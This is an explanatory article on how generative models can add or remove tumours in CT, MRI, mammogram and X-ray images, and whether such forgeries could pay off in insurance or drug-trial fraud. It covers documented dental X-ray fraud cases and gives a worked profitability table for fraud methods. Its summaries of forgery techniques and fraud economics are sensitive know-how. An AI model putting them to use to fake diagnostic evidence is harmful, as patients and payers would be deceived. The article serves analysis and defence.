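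A CT scan of the lungs can have 512 × 512 × 600 voxels (three-dimensional pixels), or more than 157 million. According to Mirsky and colleagues, the most advanced GANs of the time could handle about 2 million pixels. CT-GAN stays well within that limit because it generates only a small cube, almost 5,000 times smaller than the scan. It also has to learn only what the surroundings of a nodule look like, rather than the appearance and position of the ribs, heart and airways. The team had 888 scans for training, which is few for learning whole chests, but radiologists had marked 1,186 nodules in them. Everything outside the cube stays as the scanner recorded it, so the body still matches the patient's earlier scans.

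When Mirsky and colleagues had software paste ready-made tumours into scans, the results showed the usual cut-and-paste faults, as well as severed airways and misaligned borders. In-painting largely avoids these faults because the generator works from the surrounding image. However, scans differ in the proportions of their voxels, so the software has to rescale the cube before and after filling it, which tends to blur the result.

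Mirsky and colleagues also used the method to add brain tumours to MRI scans of the head. They found that they could control a lung nodule's size and so simulate its growth from one scan to the next, which doctors treat as a strong sign of cancer. If the forger could alter a follow-up scan too, it would seem to confirm the false diagnosis.

### Translating a whole image

In-painting requires a person or software to select the area to alter. In *Injecting and removing malignant features in mammography with CycleGAN*, Becker, Jendele and colleagues (2018) used a model that determines the area itself. They trained it on 680 mammograms from 334 patients to translate images between "healthy" and "cancer".

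A *CycleGAN* has one generator that turns healthy images into cancerous ones and another that does the reverse, each with its own discriminator. It suits this task because it can train without pictures of the same breast, on the same day, with and without a tumour, which nobody has. A discriminator alone would accept any convincing cancer mammogram, even one of a different breast, so CycleGAN translates each image to the other group and back, and training penalises any difference between the returned image and the original. This encourages the generators to keep the patient's anatomy and change only what separates the two groups.

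Becker and colleagues did not specify what cancer looks like or where it was, so they could observe what the model learned on its own. It first adjusted the contrast and brightness of the whole image. Early in training it also began to add or remove glandular tissue, which changed the overall density of the breast. Next it learned to thicken the skin. It made local changes only later, such as adding and removing masses or turning large, harmless calcium deposits into masses of fat or soft tissue.

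Brightness is not a sign of cancer. The model may have started with it because it is easy to change across the whole image, and perhaps because the two groups of images happened to differ in it. Density is more relevant, since women with dense breasts have a higher risk of cancer, and thickened skin can be a sign of the disease itself. A mass is the most specific evidence of the three, but it probably came last because it occupies a small part of the image and varies in shape and position.

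The model tended to put malignant-looking masses on top of an existing feature, such as an island of breast tissue or a benign finding. The masses it added generally looked more realistic than the areas where it removed them, probably because removing a mass requires generating the tissue that the mass had hidden.

The altered mammograms also showed a regular grid, like a faint chessboard, which became very prominent late in training. Becker and colleagues attribute it to *upsampling*, the step in which a generator enlarges a coarse internal picture into a fine one. For example, if each coarse value spreads over three neighbouring pixels and the next value starts two pixels further along, every second pixel receives contributions from two coarse values, while the pixels between receive only one. Unless training compensates exactly, the pixels alternate between lighter and darker, forming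 a grid in two dimensions.

The grid was worse in a second experiment with larger images. Becker and colleagues suggest that finer texture requires more careful changes and that their collection of images was too small for the task. Even these larger images, at 512 × 408 pixels, had only about a hundredth of the resolution of a clinical mammogram. Working on small patches at full resolution would have preserved the detail, but the model could not have taken the whole breast into account.

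Zhou and colleagues, who had 4,346 mammograms, later trained GANs to insert and remove breast cancer. The altered images reversed most of a diagnostic AI's correct answers. They measured 1728 × 1408 pixels, nearly twelve times as many pixels as in the Zurich study. As in that study, the originals had been shrunk, here from as large as 4096 × 3328 pixels, partly because GANs tend to collapse on high-resolution images.

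Altering three-dimensional scans proved even harder. Mirsky and colleagues found that a CycleGAN couldn't add realistic cancer to CT scans, and they suspected the anatomy was too complex to learn from the few examples they had. With in-painting, the finished cube also fits back into the scan without a visible border.

### From pure noise to an X-ray

GANs still account for most of the published work. Folguera-Profitós (2026) reviewed 160 studies of synthetic medical images published between January 2020 and September 2025, and 74.4% of them used GANs. But *diffusion models* are increasingly common, and they now produce the best results in medical in-painting, according to *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (Mangussi, Santos and colleagues, 2026).

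A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In training, the software takes a real image x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

xₜ = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · ε

The number a falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step t increases. When a is 0.81, the mixture contains 0.9 times the image and 0.44 times the noise, and the anatomy is still recognisable. When a is 0.01, the mixture contains only 0.1 times the image, which is almost invisible. The network receives the mixture and predicts the noise in it. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted noise and the real noise. To make a new image, the software starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time, often over hundreds of steps.

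Mangussi and colleagues give this training method as a main reason for the success of diffusion models. The network learns a fixed task with a known right answer and doesn't train against a competing network, so training is more stable and mode collapse is less of a problem. Diffusion models generate images more slowly than GANs, which need only a single pass. *Latent* diffusion models reduce this delay by compressing the image first and removing noise from the compressed version. They can also take a written description, which another network turns into numbers that guide every step.

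*RoentGen* (Chambon, Bluethgen and colleagues, 2022) used this design to generate chest X-rays from text. The team started with Stable Diffusion, a public image generator trained on everyday pictures and captions, and trained it further on X-rays from a Boston hospital and the radiologists' written conclusions. The prompt then determined whether the lungs had fluid around them, how much, and on which side. The model also followed the radiological convention of showing the patient's right side on the left of the image. The team picked each published example by hand from four attempts, so the examples look better than the model's typical output.

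*Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) describes a second version, trained on 68,000 pairs of images and reports, about twice as many as the first version. Its prompts can also specify the patient's age, sex and race. A forger could therefore request an X-ray that matches those details in a patient's file, but the ribs and heart it shows would still not be the patient's.

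By 2026 such images no longer required a specialised medical model. The Radiological Society of North America's article *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* shows X-rays of the chest, hand, neck and lower back generated by GPT-4o, a general chatbot model. Mickael Tordjman, who led the study behind the article, says such images often look too perfect, with bones that are too smooth, spines too straight and lungs too symmetrical. He adds that blood vessels form overly uniform patterns, and that fractures look unusually clean and often affect only one side of the bone. Unlike the Zurich grid, these faults may not be visible in any single patch of the X-ray, because they come from the whole image lacking the irregularities of a real body.

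### Editing a real scan with diffusion

A diffusion model can also do what CT-GAN did, and change one region of a real scan. Sedykh, Ussanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Based Tumor Inpainting for Renal Segmentation under Clinical Data Scarcity*, added kidney tumours to healthy CT scans in this way. They define a mask m that equals 1 inside the planned tumour and 0 elsewhere. After each step of noise removal, the software restores the original image y₀ outside the mask:

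y ← (1 − m) · y₀ + m · y

The network can change only the masked region, and at every step it fits that region to the real anatomy around it. Sedykh and colleagues trained their model on public collections of kidney tumour scans, then applied it to scans from a hospital in Tartu, Estonia, whose images it had never processed. An attacker therefore doesn't need scans from the target hospital to train the model. The study did not test whether the tumours would convince a radiologist.

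In a CT scan, unlike a flat X-ray, a tumour's texture and outline can jump from one slice to the next if the model fills each slice separately. Sedykh and colleagues reduced this by giving the model the two preceding slices, including any tumour it had already painted there. A large tumour can still drift gradually over many slices, because the model never processes all of it at once. They also tested a model that generates all the slices together, and measured how useful each method's images were for training software to outline tumours. Generating all the slices together needed about 60 gigabytes of graphics memory, many times as much as the slice-by-slice versions, yet did no better on any measure than using the two preceding slices. Filling each slice separately brought no consistent benefit. These measures don't show which method leaves fewer visible traces.

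*Auditing Sybil* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski et al., 2026) used a single diffusion model to remove and insert lung nodules, where CT-GAN had needed two models. The team trained it on small cubes from about 28,000 scans, without disease labels. Nodules rarely fill more than 0.1% of the lungs, so the model almost always refills a blanked region with healthy tissue. To insert a nodule, the team copied one from another patient, partly obscured it with noise, and had the model remove the noise. Too little noise leaves the nodule looking pasted in, while too much lets the model blend it in well but turns it into a different nodule.

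Researchers have used generative models to remove or move nodules in CT scans and check how this changed the score from Sybil, an AI that predicts lung cancer risk. Most research on these methods has similarly legitimate aims. Folguera-Profitós found that adding synthetic images to real training data raised diagnostic models' AUC by a median of 4.0%. Developers therefore keep improving and publishing the tools for reasons unrelated to fraud.

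The same approach works on other kinds of image. For brain MRI, *MSRepaint* (2025) uses one model to add multiple sclerosis lesions or replace them with healthy-looking tissue, following a map of where lesions should be. *Synthetic Data Generation for Long-Tail Medical Image Classification* (2026) places a skin lesion of a chosen type on a background of real skin. *Controllable Generation of Diverse Dermatological Imagery for Fair and Efficient Malignancy Classification* (2026) removes skin lesions. Human reviewers kept 309 of its 334 results and discarded the rest because of visible faults. Failures were more common when software, rather than a person, had outlined the lesion.

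Pathology slides are too large to edit in one piece, so *SCALE* (2026) edits them through a window that moves across the slide in overlapping steps. Each step starts from the image left by the previous ones, which lets a change in the tissue continue from one window into the next, much as the tumours in Tartu continued from slice to slice.

### What has become easier since 2019

The size of a whole CT scan is no longer an obstacle. *MAISI* (2024) claims to be the first attempt to generate realistic CT volumes larger than 512 × 512 × 512 voxels. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained its successor, *MAISI-v2*, on volumes of up to 512 × 512 × 768 voxels, or about 201 million, and made generation 33 times faster. Training took three weeks on 64 powerful graphics processors, but the team published the finished model, so others don't have to repeat the work. Tordjman called synthetic CT and MRI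 the logical next step after fake X-rays, though specialised software could already generate them.

Small tumours in a large synthetic body are still hard to generate, because they contribute so little to the training error that training does little to correct mistakes in them. Zhao and colleagues first gave errors inside tumours a hundred times the normal weight, but the tumours still weren't clear enough. They then had the model make two predictions from the same noise, one with the tumour and one without, and trained it to make the predictions differ inside the tumour and agree elsewhere. When they made this constraint too strong, the tumours matched their planned outlines but the rest of the body came out wrong.

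Written instructions have also replaced much of the technical work. In 2019 a forger had to assemble scans of the right disease and train a network on them. *MedForge* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) used ten text-guided editors, including the general-purpose GPT-Image and Nano-Banana, to make 30,000 images with added disease and 30,000 with disease removed. The images covered 19 conditions across chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and photographs of the retina. These totals don't show how often a single request succeeds, because the team revised the instructions repeatedly and threw out cases that never worked.

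A text instruction doesn't mark out a region as a mask does, so the software has to work out where the change belongs. *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (2026) describes a model that predicts the noise in an image with and without the instruction, then uses the places where the two predictions differ most to identify the region to edit. Without a reliable limit on the region, changes can spread. *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) warns that an edit can follow the instruction but also alter another finding or move a medical device. A tube that has shifted for no reason might reveal the forgery to someone who has the original or a recent earlier X-ray.

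*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (2026) found that diffusion methods struggled to remove large tumours completely, and that the tumours they added were often small or in the wrong place. The paper presents a rival method, so its choice of comparisons may have been unfavourable to diffusion. Resolution also remains a problem in some of the newest work. In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026), Garcia and colleagues shrank mammograms to 512 × 512 pixels to replace breast lesions with healthy tissue, then enlarged them again, which can't restore the detail lost in shrinking. Becker and colleagues used images of a similar size eight years earlier.

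Chen and colleagues asked medical experts what a careful reader should check in a suspect image. Some signs of editing are physical, such as uneven noise or an unnatural border around the edited region. Others are anatomical, such as a retinal blood vessel that breaks off. The experts also looked for disease without its usual effects. A real brain tumour often pushes nearby tissue aside and makes it swell, but an editor that adds only the tumour may leave the surrounding brain unchanged.

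## How could altered images be used to defraud insurers, and would it pay?

A provider can profit from an altered image if an insurer accepts it as proof that a patient needed treatment. The incentive is clearest in the United States, where the doctor who photographs a mole is often also paid to remove it. It is less clear whether the fraud would be profitable, because it requires an insurer that relies on software to judge the image, and dishonest providers already have simpler methods.

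### How a medical bill becomes a payment

Under *fee-for-service* payment, a doctor or hospital receives a separate fee for each visit, test and operation. More procedures bring in more revenue, whether or not patients need them. The provider gives each service and diagnosis a code, and the payer works out the fee from the codes. The codes can be very specific. Finlayson and colleagues cite V97.33XD, for a return visit by a patient who was sucked into a jet engine.

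Upcoding means billing for a more expensive diagnosis or service than the true one, for example by recording a short visit as a long one. Finlayson and colleagues cite a finding that some doctors bill the highest allowable amount more than 90% of the time. In their 2019 *Science* article, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues add that some doctors exaggerate how long an anaesthetic lasted.

Insurers process billions of claims a year, too many for people to read, so they screen them with software that increasingly uses machine learning. Providers have learned to write claims that get through. The Endocrine Society, for instance, advised doctors treating patients with obesity to bill for the conditions that make up metabolic syndrome, such as high blood pressure, instead of the syndrome itself, because insurers were likely to refuse claims that combined the codes for obesity and metabolic syndrome.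 A doctor who follows this advice submits only accurate codes but omits the one likely to trigger a refusal.

Samuel Finlayson, who led both papers, described this kind of billing game as a "proto-adversarial attack" in Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019). The comparison is fair because the provider can't change the payer's software but can adjust its input until the answer is favourable, as an attacker does with the pixels of an image.

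Nobody knows exactly how much medical fraud costs. In 2018 Finlayson and colleagues estimated up to $272 billion for 2011, and a year later they called fraud a $250 billion industry. Both figures come from the same 2014 article in the *BMJ*, so the second does not confirm the first, and the first is now dated. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the public insurance programme Medicare, uses a much broader measure. It attributes about 25% of all health spending to waste, which includes low-value care that a doctor really provided and honestly billed. None of these estimates separates out fraud that depended on an image, so they show only that the overall sums are large.

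### Who would gain

Finlayson and colleagues base their main example on a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than three thousand unnecessary operations. To prevent such operations, an insurer could require a melanoma classifier to analyse a photograph of each mole before paying for its removal. A dishonest dermatologist could then perturb photographs of harmless moles so that the classifier reported melanoma, as in the 2018 experiment. The insurer would have a genuine photograph of the right patient and a positive result on file, and the patient would have a scar from unnecessary surgery.

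A drug company could make far more from altered scans. Cancer trials often use chest scans to measure whether tumours have shrunk, and Finlayson and colleagues imagine the FDA requiring software to take these measurements so that every trial follows one standard. The company running the trial could perturb the scans taken after treatment so that the software would report smaller tumours. Finlayson and colleagues cite a study that put the median revenue from a cancer drug as high as $1.67 billion about four years after approval. They also suggest that some investigators might "adjust" a borderline result because they believe the product will save lives.

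This fraud would be harder in a randomised trial where the company doesn't know which patients received the drug, because it couldn't tell whose scans to alter. Altering all the later scans would improve the comparison group's results just as much. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the fraud could survive even if the company released the images to the public. Someone searching for signs of tampering might find none, but a radiologist who measured the tumours by hand would still get their true sizes. A trial without a comparison group, whose scans nobody measured again, would be an easier target.

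Insurers, by contrast, would gain from false negatives. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a rule that obliges insurers to cover vitrectomy, an operation that removes the gel inside the eye, whenever a diagnostic AI confirms diabetic eye disease. An insurer couldn't change the rule, but it could add noise to mildly positive retinal images so that the AI reported them as negative. Fewer patients would then qualify for surgery, and some might lose sight that an operation could have saved. But the treating ophthalmologist would still have the original photograph, and would have good reason to challenge a result that contradicted it.

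In the fourth scenario, from Mirsky and colleagues, a patient with disability insurance stages an accident, complains of symptoms, and has a small brain haemorrhage or spinal fracture added to their own scan. This content manipulation deceives the doctors who read the scan, so it doesn't require a diagnostic AI. Mirsky and colleagues point out that the payout can be very large, that nobody else risks injury, and that such evidence is hard to refute. A small bleed can also heal, so a clean scan months later would not prove the first one false. But if the patient altered only the copy on a disc, an insurer could expose the fraud by asking the hospital for its own copy.

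### From a borrowed photograph to an invisible change

Finlayson and colleagues expect fraudsters to start with simpler tricks than perturbations and to escalate as each new check by the insurer makes the previous trick harder. When an insurer first requires a positive result from a melanoma classifier, a dishonest dermatologist can send a photograph of somebody else's melanoma. This takes no technical skill, and the classifier labels the photograph correctly.

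The insurer then has to check whose skin is in the picture. Human auditors could do some of this. Software could also compare the new image with the patient's earlier ones, and Finlayson and colleagues suggest that it search all earlier submissions for images that probably show the same person under another name. With both checks in place, a fraudster can't keep reusing a small collection of melanoma photographs.

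A perturbed photograph of the right patient passes both checks. This is why Finlayson and colleagues place perturbations last in the escalation. Perturbations become worthwhile once the insurer has blocked the easier methods.

The search can't catch a fully synthetic image or a borrowed photograph that nobody has submitted before, so the easier methods could still work with a new patient, who has no earlier images.

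Since 2019 it has also been practical for a fraudster to use an image generator to paint a melanoma onto a picture of the right patient. An auditor might question a perturbed photograph, which shows a harmless mole beside a report of melanoma, but would probably agree with the software about a convincing painted one. However, anyone who examines the patient before the operation can see that their skin doesn't match the painted picture.

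### Why some cases would be hard to prosecute

A fraudulent doctor who perturbed only borderline images, on which specialists disagree anyway, would be hard to convict. A prosecutor generally has to prove that the doctor meant to deceive, and the defence could find a reputable witness to say that the removal was reasonable.

A dermatologist can produce an adversarial rotation just by turning the camera. The dermatologist could photograph a mole from five angles and submit the only picture that the classifier labels malignant, without editing it. Finlayson and colleagues call this an ethical grey zone. Whether it is fraud depends on why they chose that angle, which the image file does not record.

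This fraud is easier to detect across many cases than in a single one. A pathologist can examine each mole after its removal, and although one benign result proves nothing, an unusually high number of them is suspicious. Suppose that one in five moles removed after a positive classifier result normally turns out to be melanoma. A practice with 200 such removals should then have about 40 melanomas, and if the pathologist finds only two, the practice will struggle to explain the difference. But if the practice had perturbed only 20 of the 200 images, the expected number would fall only to 36, which is well within ordinary variation. Fraud on this smaller scale is hard to catch, but it earns only a tenth as much as perturbing all 200 images would.

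Some doctors might manipulate an algorithm for the patient's benefit. Finlayson and colleagues describe a doctor who is certain a patient needs a strong opioid but knows the insurer's risk model will block the prescription. The doctor types particular phrases or codes into the record to get it approved. Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, argues that adversarial examples are surprisingly similar to the workarounds people use to fix mistakes. On that view, whether the opioid case is a correction or an abuse depends on whether the doctor is right about the patient. An insurer that punished every such manipulation would lose a way to learn where its software fails.

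This defence is much weaker for images. A doctor who believes a mole needs removing despite a negative result can say so and appeal. Adding computed noise to the image to reverse the result hides the disagreement from the only party that could correct the model.

### Do payers let software decide on images?

The dermatologist's scheme depends on an insurer running images through a classifier and paying according to the result. In 2019 Finlayson and colleagues wrote that many insurers were beginning to require images and text as proof that claims were valid. A Medicare programme that began on January 1, 2026 shows how far one very large insurer has gone since.

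The programme is called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). CMS's *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) announced it as a six-year test of "technology-enabled" *prior authorisation*, in which a provider asks for approval before giving a treatment. It runs in six states and covers thirteen groups of services, including knee arthroscopy, skin substitutes for wounds and implanted nerve stimulators. In each state, one technology company handles the requests, usually within three days. A provider may skip the request, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

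CMS's *WISeR Model Provider and Supplier Operational Guide* lists "reports of standing x-rays" and MRI results among the evidence that a provider submits for knee arthroscopy. An X-ray report is a radiologist's written account of the image. If the company receives only text, perturbing the image to fool the payer's software would not work. Providers may also send their documents by post or fax, and faxing an X-ray would destroy changes of one or two grey levels.

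An altered image could still affect the outcome indirectly, through the radiologist's report. If somebody added signs of damage to a knee scan before the radiologist read it, the radiologist would report the damage in good faith, and the reviewing company would have no reason to doubt the report. Faint noise would not deceive the radiologist, though, unless he or she relied on an AI finding. A provider willing to lie could more easily falsify the report itself.

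WISeR does resemble the imagined scheme in its treatment of approvals. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal, while the aim for other requests is "auto-approvals" wherever possible. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2025) tells companies to process requests with both technology and clinicians, but requires a medical review only before a refusal. This protects patients from an unjust refusal by a machine but does much less to prevent fraud, because a fraudster wants an approval. If a future version of the programme accepted images and let software approve requests, a person might never review a request whose altered image had fooled the software.

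A clinician reviews each refusal, so a provider whose perturbations often failed would keep sending harmless-looking cases to a human expert. The companies also have a financial reason to be strict, since they receive a share of the savings when a request does not lead to a paid claim.

Under WISeR, some providers would also have little reason to alter images, because the company would rarely ask them for evidence. From 2026, providers can earn an exemption if they submit at least ten requests in an assessment period and the company approves a high enough share of them. They then skip both prior authorisation and review before payment, usually for at least a year. The company may still ask for documents to check that they follow the rules, but no more than ten times a year.

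The programme has also shown that such reviews can reduce providers' income. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports on a *JAMA* study of the programme's first six months. In the six states, the use of epidural steroid injections fell by about 15% and that of other targeted services by about 20%, relative to other states. Providers who lost this income have a motive to get around the review, though the figures don't show whether any have tried, or how much of the care no longer provided was unnecessary.

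The payer's side has produced more visible trouble. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters that CMS sent between January and March 2026, challenging four of the six companies over backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of refusals. These disputes make the motive in the retinal scenario more believable but the method less so, because a company that wants to refuse more claims can interpret the rules strictly or answer slowly, with much less legal risk than tampering with a patient's images. CMS has also tried to weaken the motive. It audits the companies' decisions and penalises inaccurate ones, and a company loses its payment for a case when an appeal against the refusal succeeds.

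WISeR's rules do not bind private insurers. In its guide for the companies, CMS says that private plans have already used AI successfully in prior authorisation, but it does not say that their software reads images. Dental insurance would suit the scenario better than knee surgery, because dentists routinely send X-rays with their claims. The danger would still depend on whether the software can release a payment by itself or only selects claims for a dentist to review.

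### The cheaper-fraud objection

Even if a payer let a classifier decide, a fraudster might not need imperceptible perturbations. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service that somebody would want to attack and where the altered input had to be indistinguishable from the original, but found no compelling example. Attackers would sometimes benefit from subtlety, but they could nearly always succeed with a cruder change or a different starting image.

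One of their examples, cheque fraud, is close to insurance fraud. Other researchers had suggested that a criminal could perturb a cheque so that a bank's software read a larger amount than the one written on it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that cheque fraud already works without machine learning. The perturbation might even make the fraud easier to catch, since a bank teller who looked at the picture would see that the written amount did not match the transaction, whereas a traditional forgery shows the amount the criminal wants. The perturbed mole has the same defect, because a clinician who looked at the image could see that it did not match the diagnosis.

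They also describe a *test set attack*, in which the attacker submits unaltered images and waits for the model to make a mistake. The 2018 skin model misclassified about one in eight unaltered photographs. If it was wrong equally often about harmless moles, a dermatologist who submitted 1,000 of them would get around 120 false positives. A provider can also bill for an operation that never took place, or for a more expensive one than was performed.

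Finlayson used the same reasoning to dismiss the idea that a doctor would manipulate diagnoses to commit murder. "There's way more effective ways to kill a person," he told Axios. He thought billing was different because providers and payers already compete over it every day.

The best reply to Gilmer and colleagues is that fraudsters are predicted to escalate as payers add checks. Borrowed photographs and crude edits are easy options only while nobody checks for them, and a payer can rule them out with identity checks and audits. Gilmer and colleagues also concede that a subtle attack may be easier to deny and may go undetected for longer. Those advantages matter more in medical billing than in most of their examples, because one provider submits claims to the same payer for years. But the altered photograph doesn't have to be indistinguishable from the original, because the payer never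 sees the original. It only has to look like an ordinary picture of the right patient, so a fraudster could use rotation, lighting changes or painted lesions, not only faint noise.

### A worked comparison

In an example with invented figures, a dermatology practice wants payment for 200 unnecessary removals a year at $300 each, and the insurer pays only if its melanoma classifier gives a positive result. Getting caught would cost the practice $1 million in repayments, fines and lost income. A borrowed melanoma photograph produces a positive result 95% of the time. A perturbed photograph does so 60% of the time, which is close to the result of the 2018 attack on skin images without access to the target model. The practice could instead upcode 1,000 ordinary visits by $40 each. The expected profit is the extra income, minus the cost of the method, minus the chance of getting caught multiplied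 by $1 million.

| Method | Extra income | Cost | Yearly chance of getting caught | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upcoding visits | $40,000 | $0 | 2% | $20,000 |
| Borrowed photograph, no identity checks | $57,000 | $1,000 | 1% | $46,000 |
| Borrowed photograph, identity checks | $57,000 | $1,000 | 30% | −$244,000 |
| Perturbed photograph of the right patient | $36,000 | $20,000 | 1% | $6,000 |

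The borrowed photograph is by far the best choice unless there are identity checks, which make it disastrous, as the escalation argument predicts. The perturbed photograph remains slightly profitable with checks, but it earns less than upcoding and would lose money if the yearly chance of getting caught were above 1.6%. The table assumes 1%, which may well be too low, because the classifier would reject 80 of the 200 photographs and, under a rule like WISeR's, a clinician would look at each rejected one. The clinician would not see the noise, but would notice a practice that kept asking to remove harmless moles.

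The answer also depends heavily on the $20,000 figure for the expertise and testing that an attack requires. Finlayson and colleagues thought that modern software could turn their attack into a commodity fairly easily. If somebody sold a ready-made tool for $1,000, the expected profit would rise to $25,000, more than upcoding earns. A dishonest practice can also both upcode its visits and perturb its photographs, so a cheaper fraud does not by itself remove the motive for a more expensive one.

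### Act early or wait?

Finlayson and colleagues leave open whether health systems should deal with this threat now or later. They compare it to the early internet, whose designers left users to solve many problems at the edges of the network rather than building every solution into it. This approach, sometimes called the "procrastination principle", often keeps a system simple and flexible, because people who solve a problem before it arises may misjudge it.

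The same could happen here. Rules written for the attacks of 2019 might have focused on faint noise and missed the painted lesions that text-guided editors now make easy. Regulators could also bar diagnostic AI from use until it resists attack, but Finlayson and colleagues warned that this might do more harm than good. Nobody had yet built models that were both highly accurate and robust, so patients would have to do without useful software in the meantime. Slee thought even the milder measures Finlayson and colleagues recommended might do more harm than good.

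The main argument for acting early is that hospitals change slowly. Finlayson and colleagues point out that in 2013 most American hospitals still used a 1978 edition of diagnostic codes, although its replacement had come out in 1990. By one estimate, switching would cost a major health centre up to $20 million and take up to 15 years. A defence that depends on new hospital software could therefore arrive many years after the first fraud. Finlayson and colleagues favour small steps that would help against many kinds of tampering, such as storing a digital fingerprint of each image when the scanner or camera produces it.

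A payer can act faster than a hospital because it decides what evidence to accept. While it asks only for written reports, perturbations aimed at its own software pose little risk. The danger starts when a classifier's result can trigger payment, and the payer decides when to allow that. From the first day, it could require proof of each image's origin and have clinicians check every refusal and a random sample of approvals. Both safeguards would be harder to introduce once providers depended on automatic payment.

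## Have altered medical images been used outside the laboratory?

People have used false medical images outside the laboratory, and the documented cases come mainly from dental insurance. In these cases, dentists copied X-rays, edited them or took them at a misleading moment, none of which required AI. There is much less evidence of more sophisticated methods.

### A crown in New Mexico

The strongest case began in December 2018, when the insurer Delta Dental complained to New Mexico's dental board about a dentist who had submitted several claims for a crown. It alleged that one of his X-rays seemed to have false signs of advanced decay. After two hearings in 2019, the board found that he had falsified an X-ray and filed false claims to get paid for unnecessary treatment, and it revoked his licence.

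The US District Court for the District of New Mexico quotes the board's reasoning in *Gardner v. Schumacher et al* (2021). The insurer had received two X-rays of the tooth, which were identical except that only the later one showed decay. The angle was exactly the same in both, which the board considered physically impossible unless the dentist had taken one immediately after the other. Both had the same stray dot at the upper right. The earlier X-ray had diagonally cut corners, and the later one had square corners with the outline of the diagonal cuts visible inside them. The board concluded that the later X-ray was a copy of the earlier one.

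This comparison required no forensic software, but was possible only because the insurer had received both versions. If the dentist had sent only the X-ray with decay, the angle and the dot would have proved nothing.

The case also has weaknesses. A witness for the insurer testified that he believed it no longer had the image the dentist had sent, so the board worked from photocopies. The board found that the dentist had the original X-rays and refused to hand them over. The dentist argued in federal court that he could not examine the evidence properly and that the board's members had a financial interest in their contracts with Delta Dental. In January 2021 the judge refused to suspend the revocation. He thought the photocopies had probably not put the dentist at risk of a wrong decision and that the members were probably impartial.

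In this ruling, the judge was deciding only whether to grant a temporary order, and he wrote that his findings would not bind anyone at trial. Michael W. Davis, a dentist who writes about fraud in the trade magazine Dentistry Today, therefore goes too far in treating the ruling as confirmation that the accused dentist altered the X-rays. The finding of falsification came from the board, and a state court dismissed the accused dentist's appeal against it. His lawyer says the court did not consider the merits. In April 2026 he filed a federal appeal in another case against the board, according to Justia's court docket, *Gardner v. New Mexico Board of Dental Health, et al* (2026).

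### Real X-rays used dishonestly

A dentist can also deceive an insurer with an unedited X-ray. In March 2022 a federal jury convicted Scott Charmoli, a Wisconsin dentist, of five counts of health care fraud and two of making false statements. Kenosha News' *Wisconsin Dentist Convicted Of Breaking Teeth In Health Insurance Scam* (2022) reports that he broke patients' teeth and claimed they needed crowns. According to Dentistry Today, he drilled away parts of the teeth, X-rayed the damage and sent the X-rays to insurers as pre-treatment images.

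These X-rays showed the right patients and real damage, and the dentist lied only about when he had taken them, so examining the pixels would not have exposed the fraud. His billing, however, was unusual. He charged more than $4.2 million for crowns between 2016 and 2019, and in each of those years he ranked at or above the 95th percentile of Wisconsin dentists for crowns in one insurer's data.

Other cases involve an X-ray that may show the wrong person. AAFS (2006), a conference abstract from the American Academy of Forensic Sciences, describes a dentist who claimed, shortly before his trial, to have found a copy of a child's missing X-ray. A second dentist, who had examined the patients, testified that the copy did not match his own X-rays of the child, but a faculty member at a California dental school believed that they showed the same person. The case was still undecided at the time,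 so it doesn't establish fraud, but it shows how hard it can be for experts to tell whether two X-rays show the same person.

Pearl, a company that sells software for detecting dental fraud, has reported more blatant examples. It told Dentistry Today that one provider had used the same X-ray of a toothless mouth to get dentures approved for almost 40 patients. Another had submitted one patient's full set of X-rays 18 times. Pearl profits from concern about fraud, and it did not name the providers or point to any convictions. Still, exact duplicates are fairly easy to verify, and the claims are specific enough to be plausible. Davis notes that the software could find only identical images, so it would have missed edited X-rays.

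### What insurers report about AI

Insurers have begun to report fraud that uses AI, but their examples are not medical images. *AI is making health insurance fraud faster, cheaper and harder to detect* (Recamara, 2026) quotes Kurt Spear, who oversees fraud investigations at the US health insurer Highmark. Spear said his industry had expected fraudsters to use AI against it and was "starting to see that". The article describes invented medical records and automated phone calls.

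It also describes criminal charges from June 2025, when US prosecutors accused two marketing executives of using AI to make fake recordings of Medicare patients agreeing to receive products. The recordings allegedly supported about $703 million in fraudulent claims. The alleged fraud is serious, but nobody makes a diagnosis from such a recording, a forged invoice, or a deepfake video in which a well-known doctor appears to recommend a pill. Counting them all as "medical deepfakes" would make altered scans seem better documented than they are.

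Warnings about fake images in insurance tend to come from companies that sell a remedy. *A new fraud threat for insurers* (Davison, 2026), from the software company SAS, presents images of a car crash, a cracked coffee table and a coffee stain on a chair, which SAS fabricated to show how easy it is. It also describes an insurer that asked for help with a surge of fraudulent receipts. If that account is right, some claimants already send insurers fake images, but it provides no evidence about X-rays or scans.

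### Tests on insurers and a hospital

A 1999 study in the *Journal of the American Dental Association* tested whether insurers would accept altered dental X-rays. The researchers added decay, fractures, large fillings and signs of infection to the images and sent them to insurance companies. *Study*, an article on the dental news site DrBicuspid, reports that the companies approved compensation every time. But according to the passage that Dentistry Today quotes from the study, the companies only authorised the proposed treatment in advance, which could have led to payment.

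The study showed that altered images could get past real reviewers, even when editing them took more skill. Neither article gives the number of requests, and a result from 1999 can't establish how often insurers would approve such requests now. DrBicuspid also describes a later review of the subject by researchers in Ghent, who outlined the potential for fraud but cited no actual incidents. The problem predates digital images. Allan Farman, a dental radiologist, told the site that simply overexposing or underexposing film could change how a disease looked.

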